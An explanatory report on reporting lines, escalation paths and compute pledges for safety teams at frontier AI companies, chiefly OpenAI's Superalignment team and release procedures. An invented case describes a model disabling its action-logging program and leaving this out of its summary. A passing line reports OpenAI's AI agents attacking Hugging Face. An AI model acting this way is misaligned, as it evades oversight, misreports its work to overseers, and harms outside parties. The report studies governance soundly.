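# Reporting lines, escalation and progress reporting for safety teams in frontier AI companies

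## How a safety team answers to its company, and how the company answers to it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. They employ safety teams to study, measure or reduce the dangers of their own models. A safety team reports to managers who also have products to release, and it depends on them for nearly all its resources. Besides the team's research, it therefore matters who sets its budget, where its warnings go, who can overrule it, and what the company tells outsiders about its progress. Most of the public record on these arrangements concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of it comes from company statements, leaks and departing staff, and these accounts often conflict.

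### What the teams do and what they depend on

Some safety researchers run evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on alignment, the problem of making a model reliably do what its developers intend, or build safeguards such as filters that block harmful answers.

All safety teams need compute, the computing power used to train and study models. This mostly means specialised chips, which the teams training the next product also want. Safety teams also need staff, access to unreleased models, sometimes without the safeguards that the public versions will have, and enough time before a release for their test results to inform the decision to launch. They also need somebody with authority to read those results and be required to respond.

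*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of "responsible AI" work, which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe working to timelines and budgets that product teams set, settling for surface-level tests, and meeting resistance from leaders when their work costs money or delays a launch. Some feared that their reviews were becoming "check-the-box" exercises. Most of the studies rely on interviews, so they record how practitioners see their own situation. They also cover startups and many kinds of technology firms, so they apply to frontier companies only by analogy.

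### Two directions of accountability

A team's *reporting line* is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its budget and priorities. An *escalation path* is the route a concern takes to people who have the power to act on it. This path may follow the reporting line or bypass it, as when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has breached its safety framework. The framework is the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them.

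A *decision right* is the authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or release. Many safety staff can only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety decisions.

The safety team accounts to management for which tests it ran, what they cost and how far anyone can rely on the results. Management, in turn, accounts to the team for the chips, staff, time and attention it promised. Companies have long had effective ways to hold a team accountable, such as budgets, performance reviews and dismissal. A safety team has very little power to make management keep its promises, and cannot, for example, cut an executive's pay for delivering only half the chips he promised.

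A *progress metric* is a stated measure of safety work that somebody can use to check the company, such as a share of compute, a dated goal or a test result. "Forty safety researchers by June" can be checked in a way that "We take safety seriously" can't, although people could still argue about who counts as a safety researcher.

### The three lines of defence

In other industries, the standard scheme for deciding who checks whom in risk management is the three-lines-of-defence model. It probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, maintains the best-known version. Its revision, IIA (2020), renamed the scheme the Three Lines Model. According to Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), the word "defence" was dropped because it suggested controlling and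 avoiding risk.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) works out how AI companies could adopt the model. Jonas Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, is a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. According to his GovAI staff page, *Jonas Freund*, he regularly advises frontier AI companies. His proposal assigns the roles as follows.

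| Line | Task | Who would hold it at an AI company | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: builders | Make the product and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer | Management |
| Second: checkers | Supply expertise to the builders, monitor them and challenge them | A risk team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff | Management, with a further line from the chief risk officer to the board's risk committee |
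| Third: internal auditors | Assess whether the builders' and checkers' work holds up | An audit team under a chief audit executive | The board, usually its audit committee |

Safety teams fit this table badly. Schuett writes that technical safety and governance teams could act as checkers, but they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he suggests that companies should arguably avoid giving them that role. A team that invents an alignment technique is also a builder, so when it tests the next model, it may be checking its own invention.

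The table also omits management's promises to a safety team. In the model, the board delegates to management and oversees the auditors, and both report to the board and coordinate with each other. Executives and safety researchers all belong to management, so a broken promise between them is an internal matter unless an auditor identifies it.

Schuett defends the auditors at greater length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, revised 2024). "Internal audit" here means a specific unit, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board on whether the company's risk management works. Schuett starts from what economists call a principal-agent problem. The directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The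 chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

Schuett expects three benefits. First, auditors could find practices that do not work, such as evaluations that omit a dangerous capability or whose results the model's own developers interpret too favorably. He singles out the safety frameworks of the time, which committed companies to pause if their safeguards fell short. Because a pause is expensive, the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards suffice, and an auditor could sit in on the meetings and read the documents. Second, the board would get another source of information. His example is OpenAI's directors, who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them, though Schuett says it is hard to tell what an audit function would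 have changed. Third, auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers.

From public information, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit unit, although large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet do have internal auditors. This had not obviously changed by the end of 2025. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside organisations were testing particular models and certifying information security, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance as a whole or compliance with the safety frameworks. They propose audits of both, including decision rights and escalation paths, and expect these to be cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models.

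### Structure without influence

A company can fill every role in the table without changing how it handles risk in practice. *Changing banking for good* (2013), by the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made this criticism of banks, many of which had adopted the three lines model with their regulators' encouragement. It said that the system appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", and that risk, compliance and audit officers "lacked the status to challenge front-line staff" (quoted by the consultancy Rhizome, 2019). *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), by the financial markets standards body FMSB, still listed disputed accountabilities and siloed knowledge among the difficulties the model had contributed to.

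Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau. In 2017 it had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but attackers got in through known software vulnerabilities that nobody had patched.

Outsiders who read a company's documents can easily miss the difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether designated people can advise and challenge management on risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 50% on this because its framework names a Frontier AI Governance Board, which the assessors assumed would do this. All four of the board's members hold posts in the company, and readers can't tell from a framework whether they have ever challenged anyone.

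In reply, Schuett accepts in the 2022 paper that some practices "look good on paper, but do not work in practice". He counts this among the best arguments for the model, since finding such practices is the auditors' job, but he concedes that success depends on their ability and willingness to look. In the later paper, he adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He thinks these limits call for outside auditors as a complement and, eventually, for regulation, because developers should not "grade their own homework".

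The reply works best when the problem is that directors lack information. A competent auditor can correct directors who wrongly believe that the company is following its safety framework. The reply is weaker against the Commission's complaint, which was about status, because an auditor may deliver an accurate report to directors who have no wish to act on it. There is also little data to settle the question. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, which Schuett cites, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better but still thin. One survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but this doesn't show that risk actually declined more.

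### One concern on its way to the board

An invented case shows where a warning can get lost. Petra is a safety researcher at a company that will release a model in nine days. She runs the model 200 times on a routine task, tidying up a collection of code. In 14 of the runs, it switches off the program that logs its actions and leaves this out of its summary. She thinks the release should wait until she knows why. Her team lead, the head of research and the chief executive are between her and the board in the reporting line.

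The concern goes no further than Petra's lead if **nobody recognises it as serious**. He has seen odd results from this test before and suspects a bug. He may be right. To find out, Petra would have to run the test 2,000 times, and the team has neither the chips nor the time. The finding is then treated as minor for lack of compute, without anyone having decided that it is.

Suppose she persuades her lead, who writes to the head of research. The next danger is that **somebody does not pass the warning on**. The head of research, who is responsible for the release date, mentions only "some logging anomalies, under investigation" in her weekly note to the chief executive, which is true but incomplete. Schuett reports the criticism that checkers in the three lines may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them. A chief executive who reads only summaries has the same problem.

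If the full finding reaches the chief executive, he may still overrule it. This is not necessarily a failure, because someone has to make the final decision, safety researchers can be wrong, and close monitoring after the release might be a reasonable response to a behaviour that appeared in 7% of runs and did no damage. It matters a good deal whether he gives reasons, whether the company's own framework permits the release, and whether the board learns of the dispute while it can still intervene.

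Finally, **the company may punish Petra**. It could dismiss her, or more quietly take her off the project and end her access to the model. Schuett imagines a similar case, in which an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Colleagues notice such treatment, and the next researcher who finds 14 strange runs may decide they were probably caused by a bug and not report them.

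Petra could go to an internal auditor instead of the head of research, and the auditor could take the matter to the board without asking the chief executive. The details would also stay inside the company, which Schuett considers important when the information is itself dangerous. But an auditor without training in machine learning could not tell a bug from a warning any better than her lead could. Gomez and colleagues put even a rapid review, with limited assurance, at six to eight weeks, and Petra has nine days. They put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so such a review could still establish who knew what in time for the next one.

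### Four questions for the real cases

Real disputes leave a patchier record than Petra's, and the people involved contest parts of it. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What did the company promise in writing? A blog post binds it less than a contract does, and a spoken assurance leaves almost nothing to check.
2. Who could check whether it kept the promise? Sometimes only the executives who made it have the figures.
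3. Who could overrule the safety team, and did that person also answer for the release date?
4. What happened under pressure? A commitment that has never cost the company a launch or a customer remains largely untested.

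## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people who knew its work were telling a reporter that it had never received most of the promised computing power. People still disagree about whether OpenAI broke its promise, largely because of how the company worded it.

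### The announcement

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges. OpenAI explained in a footnote that solving the problem included giving evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success.

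The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use huge amounts of compute to multiply its work. The researchers would use AI systems to help people judge answers too difficult for them to judge alone, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. They would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their methods caught them. This work requires training and running models, so a team short of chips could do it only on a small scale. Leike was pleased with the allocation at the time, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

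### The refused requests

Most of what outsiders know about the following months comes from an article by Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune magazine. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) relied on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said that each team at OpenAI had a regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that researchers who needed more in between could request "flex" compute. According to these sources, the Superalignment team received far less than 20% in its regular budget, and the company's leaders routinely rejected its flex requests.

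Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Murati, at least, was one of the builders in the three lines model, and she needed the same chips to make products.

Sutskever's seat on OpenAI's board made him a powerful advocate for the team in its first few months. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and gave him the news. After the staff rebelled, Altman came back and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work or helped direct the team again, which left it with no member influential enough to argue for its compute.

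Five of the six sources said the compute shortage grew worse after this, but the sixth disagreed, saying the team had been short from the beginning. The allocation depended on one man's standing with his colleagues if the five are right, whereas the sixth account would mean that even a co-leader with a seat on the board could not obtain the promised compute.

All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Their agreement is some evidence, but they were anonymous, the article cites no budget documents, and people close to a disbanded team may share its grievances. Some stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, and others because they feared losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of those shares if they criticised the company. Altman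 said he had been unaware of that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One source said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### The resignations and the end of the team

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, shortly after Sutskever announced that he was leaving, Leike posted "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). That Friday, he explained in a series of posts on X that he had disagreed with the leadership over its "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He wrote that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

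Leike's posts support the claim that the team was short of chips, though he did not say how short. He wrote them under his own name and, as the team's co-leader, was in a position to know.

OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, of whom there were about 25, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". Kahn understood them to favour testing the models under development over theoretical work on how to make future models safe.

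OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them in a separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this, though he accepted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building the models may learn of problems earlier and have more influence on the design. But once they are spread across other teams, they no longer have their own compute budget to compare with the promised 20%. The change was the first of several reorganisations of OpenAI's safety teams.

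### The estimate of 1 to 2%

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The newsletter Tech Brew reports that the investigation found the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

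Tech Brew does not attribute the 1% to 2% figure to any document or person. It describes hundreds of pages of internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes are very unlikely to be the source, because he took them while working at OpenAI and left about two years before the team was formed.

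The estimate fits what Kahn's sources told him, but it may not be independent of them, since the same people could have spoken to both publications. It is also unclear whether the estimate refers to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to the larger amount the company had later. If the chips were old, the team's share of computing power was smaller than its share of chips.

### How much compute 20% could mean

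One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this. A company has 100,000 identical chips on the day of its pledge. It uses all of them in the first year, 200,000 in the second, 400,000 in the third and 800,000 in the fourth. Over the four years, it uses 1.5 million chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

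| What the promise means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Team's total, in chip-years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the starting stock, for one year | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, spread over four years | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's total | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

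The team gets fifteen times as much compute in the bottom row as in either of the others. A middle option is for the company to give the team 20,000 chips for all four years, which comes to 80,000 chip-years, or 5.3% of the total.

OpenAI's words "secured to date" suggest a fixed stock, which is evidence against the bottom row. Many readers missed this or had no chance to notice it. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include chips it had yet to buy. The word "secured" is also vague, since a company may count chips it has ordered but not received.

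Suppose the invented company gives its safety team 1,500 chips in the first year, and the team's leader complains that she was promised 20,000. The head of research replies that the team will get 1,500 a year for three years and 15,500 in the fourth, which adds up to 20,000 chip-years. She can't prove him wrong until the fourth year is over. If he keeps his word, the company will have met its pledge of a fifth without giving the team even 2% of its compute in any year.

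Kahn's sources were in much the same position. They could report that the team had received far less compute than it expected and that management kept refusing its requests, but they could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise. The promise covered four years and only ten months had passed, so on the most lenient interpretation most of the compute was not yet due. Only OpenAI had the figures for how much compute it had secured and how that compute had been used.

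After OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, the dispute turned to who the promise was for, because OpenAI could no longer keep a promise made to that team specifically.

### Whether the promise was to the team

In a letter of 22 July 2024, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to spend "20 percent of its computing resources" on AI safety research. Their wording left out "secured to date". They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

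Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a letter that the company would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He did not say in the letter how much the company had used so far. He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. In a post on 1 August, Altman likewise described a commitment of at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

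The original post gives some support to OpenAI's position. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said "we expect many teams to contribute". Under that wording, another group that tested the team's methods on a large model could reasonably have claimed some of the compute.

Critics reply by citing the same text, whose opening paragraph introduces the team, its leaders and the 20% in a single sentence and dedicates the compute "to this effort". They add that people in and around OpenAI had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. A later paragraph is harder for the company to explain, because in it OpenAI described the team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. That separates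 the 20%, which was for the problem of controlling systems smarter than people, from work on ChatGPT's safety.

The critics have the stronger argument. OpenAI can fairly say that other teams were meant to share the compute, but the text does not cover every kind of safety work. The difference could be very large. If the invented company already uses 18,000 chips to filter harmful answers and test new products, a pledge of 20,000 for "safety" leaves its alignment researchers with 2,000. OpenAI's newer monitoring of its models might also count under Altman's wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the compute this monitoring uses, which is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023.

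Some critics concede that the promise, read literally, may not require OpenAI to provide any compute before 2027. But they argue that the company violated the spirit of the promise by turning down the team's requests for compute without offering any plan for when it would provide it.

### What an enforceable promise would have contained

OpenAI's promise did not state the total of which the company would give 20%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains a method that could establish such a total, although its purpose is to verify an industry-wide slowdown. Under the proposal, every company would log all its computing work in GPU-hours, the hours for which its chips run, and record details such as the type of chip, the user and the model for each entry. The company would weight the hours by type of chip, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour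 on a new one. It would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the result.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand possible mislabeling by a company under pressure. They argue that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. Even an error of six percentage points would still leave 2% distinguishable from 20%.

A schedule would have stopped management from postponing most of the compute to the last year. The usual objection is that nobody knows in advance how many chips safety research can use well, so a guaranteed share may go to weak projects while better ones wait. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers some evidence on this from an economic model in which a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. With the fixed shares Gan tested,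 committing before knowing how well safety research would work did little harm, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

Early spending also does better in the main scenario of Gan's model, provided that the extra compute comes from customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, such spending lowers it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The simulation assumes the risks, so its results don't measure how dangerous AI is. But they suggest that holding back most of the compute until the fourth year would lose much of the benefit, since early research has longer to reduce later risks.

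OpenAI also needed to make someone responsible for delivering the promised compute. It named two people to lead the research, but no one for this job. McGrew relayed the refusals and several executives shared in the decisions, but none of them had publicly accepted responsibility for the 20%. The person responsible would need the authority to decide the allocation and a duty to explain any shortfall, preferably to the board.

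Finally, the company would have had to publish what it had done. The invented company's whole commitment could read: "In each of the next four years, research on controlling systems smarter than people will receive at least 5,000 chip-years, measured in today's chips. The chief operating officer is responsible for this. Every January we will publish the amount, after an outside auditor has checked it." Anyone could tell within a year whether the company had complied. Penalties would still require a contract or a law, but the safety team would no longer need anonymous leaks to show that it had received less than it was promised.

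### What companies publish now

Anthropic has come closest to reporting regularly on how much compute it uses for safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic intends to publish its new measures regularly, and says outside evaluators with access to its internal systems will monitor figures like these.

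The 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%. It is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of total compute would be lower. But The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* notes that Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. This lowers the figure. The figure also covers only one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic made no promise about it.

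Staff numbers are harder to find. In early 2026 the main companies declined to tell a columnist how many people they employed on safety, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports the firm's estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. The first three companies called the estimate too low but would not supply their own. Anthropic said the 119 people attributed to it left out many whose daily work is reducing risks, since safety is part of the job in all its key teams.

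OpenAI has since reported that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers moving over from other work, and says that growth picked up after July, when its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The figure doesn't show what share of OpenAI's research effort went to safety and alignment. If the total amount of research stayed the same, that share could have risen from 5% to 9%, or from 20% to 35%.

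## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, decides whether the company releases a model. A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), advises him, and the board can reverse his decision. OpenAI first wrote down these rules in December 2023 in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and revised them in April 2025. In 2026 the company paused training more than once and held back a model it had planned to release, but outsiders know little about what the SAG or the board did in those cases.

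### The written procedure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases a known risk of such harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

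Suppose a model is very good at finding security flaws. Staff first set a score that would indicate danger, then run automated tests on the model. They submit the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator.

If the SAG concludes that the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The SAG may recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It may also propose a narrower release, for example to customers the company has vetted. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still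 reducing the risk.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or his delegate, who makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". He can also decide without hearing from the SAG, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". After that, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "can review decisions" and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course.

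Suppose the team wanted its filters to stop 99% of test attacks by the invented model, but they stop 90%. The SAG recommends releasing the model only to vetted customers. The chief executive thinks 90% is enough and releases it to everyone. The procedure doesn't require him to wait for the SSC. If the directors learn of the disagreement a week later, they can still order him to withdraw the model, but attackers will have had it for a week.

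The SAG does have some binding powers. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could come about, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can therefore force management to put a model through the procedure, though it can't force them to accept the result.

Management also appoints the SAG's members and chair, for one-year terms. OpenAI says that rotation brings in fresh perspectives and reappointment preserves experience. But a member who opposed several releases would need the people she opposed to reappoint her. So giving the SAG a veto might change less than it seems, as long as management chooses its members.

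Two other provisions affect how freely the chief executive can overrule the group. The first is that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must determine that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. The second constrains the chief executive by letting employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who discovered this way that he had ignored the SAG's advice could report a suspected violation under the company's policy for raising concerns.

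### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version (OpenAI, 2023) also gave the chief executive the final decision and the board the right to reverse it. The two versions differ more in what the directors receive without asking.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | The Preparedness team sends a monthly report to the SAG, management and the board | Staff send the SAG reports on each model that the framework covers |
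| The SAG's recommendation | Goes to management, with a copy to the board | Goes to management |
| The board's information | Documents arrive "without needing to proactively ask" | The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Appointment of the SAG | By management, in consultation with the board | By management |
| Final decision | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive or his delegate |
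| Reversal | The board may reverse a decision | The board may reverse a decision |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |

When OpenAI announced the first version, it promised to send the SAG's reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors" (quoted by ETV Bharat). In the case of the invented model, directors who receive the recommendation on the same day as the chief executive can object before the release. If they rely on him for a briefing, they may get a shorter version or get it too late to object.

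The board may still hear as much as before. In September 2024, OpenAI promised the SSC briefings on the safety evaluations of major releases and "regular reports" on its models, and the 2025 framework did not withdraw that promise. But directors would find it harder to notice a missing "regular" report than a missing monthly one, because it has no due date, and management decides what goes into a briefing. The SAG's chair, management or the board could change the 2023 monthly schedule, though.

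The test for release also changed. Under the 2023 rules, staff scored a model's risk after adding safeguards, and OpenAI could release it only if the score was "medium" or lower. The newer rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a reasonable objection to its old method, which was to rerun the same capability tests on the model with safeguards. A model may refuse every question in a test and still give harmful answers to a determined attacker, so it makes sense to examine each safeguard separately. But "sufficiently" leaves more to the judgement of the person who decides, who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

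### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee with two other outside directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and with Sam Altman. The other five members were senior technical staff at OpenAI, so six of the nine original members worked for the company. Altman made the final decisions on releases and also sat on the committee that advised the board about safety.

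This arrangement made some sense if the committee's main job was to review the company's processes, because people who run safety tests know where the tests are poor. That review was the committee's first task and took 90 days. But the arrangement was a bad one for judging whether Altman had made the right decision about a particular model.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board as a result of its own review. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and the staff members were no longer on it. By then the committee had reviewed the criteria and test results for the launch of o1, which OpenAI released that month.

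OpenAI gave the SSC, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves it unclear whether the committee's four members could delay a release alone. The 2025 framework suggests that they could not, because it allows the committee to review a decision and the board to reverse it. Altman had rejoined the board in March 2024.

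The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a stronger rule in October 2025, as a condition of not opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. According to Delaware's summary, the SSC itself can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. These powers are much closer to a decision right than anything in the Preparedness Framework. The SSC's chair sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. He does not sit on the board of the business, but he may attend its meetings as an observer.

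The SSC was still a committee of the Foundation's board in 2026. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, management presents important changes to the document to the SSC "for oversight". The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 procedure for the rules on releases.

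The SSC is not publicly known to have delayed a release. The Associated Press asked Kolter about this in November 2025, and he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has delayed some releases or approved them all. Confidentiality may make directors and staff franker with each other, and some findings about dangerous models should stay secret. But OpenAI could publish the number of releases the SSC has delayed without revealing anything about the models.

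### Earlier disputes over approval and testing

The best-known disputes over OpenAI's safety approvals predate the SSC. The earliest were about GPT-4 and a joint safety board that OpenAI had set up with Microsoft, its largest investor, to approve releases.

A 2025 Wall Street Journal extract from *The Optimist*, a book by the newspaper's reporter Keach Hagey, describes two episodes from the winter of 2022. OpenAI's directors were discussing three contentious additions to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

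The evidence for the Indian trial is stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the trial to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account, then acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version of the model before the joint board had reviewed it. The story about the three additions relies more on the recollections of people who later fell out with Altman, and he may have misunderstood what the joint board had approved. In both episodes, though, the directors could not rely on management to tell them whether a safety approval existed.

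A year later, on 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Toner, had agreed to leave the board.

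People disagree about how much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in an interview two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors may have no objection to a particular product and still conclude that they can't oversee a chief executive whose reports they don't believe.

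The crisis is indirect evidence about releases, since the board was trying to remove Altman, not stop a model. Employees threatened to resign over his dismissal, but few would do so over a three-week delay. Still, if a chief executive resists an order to delay, the board's last resort is to dismiss him, and every later director knows that the last attempt ended with Altman's return. OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework, which gave the board the right to reverse decisions, on 18 December 2023, less than a month after he returned.

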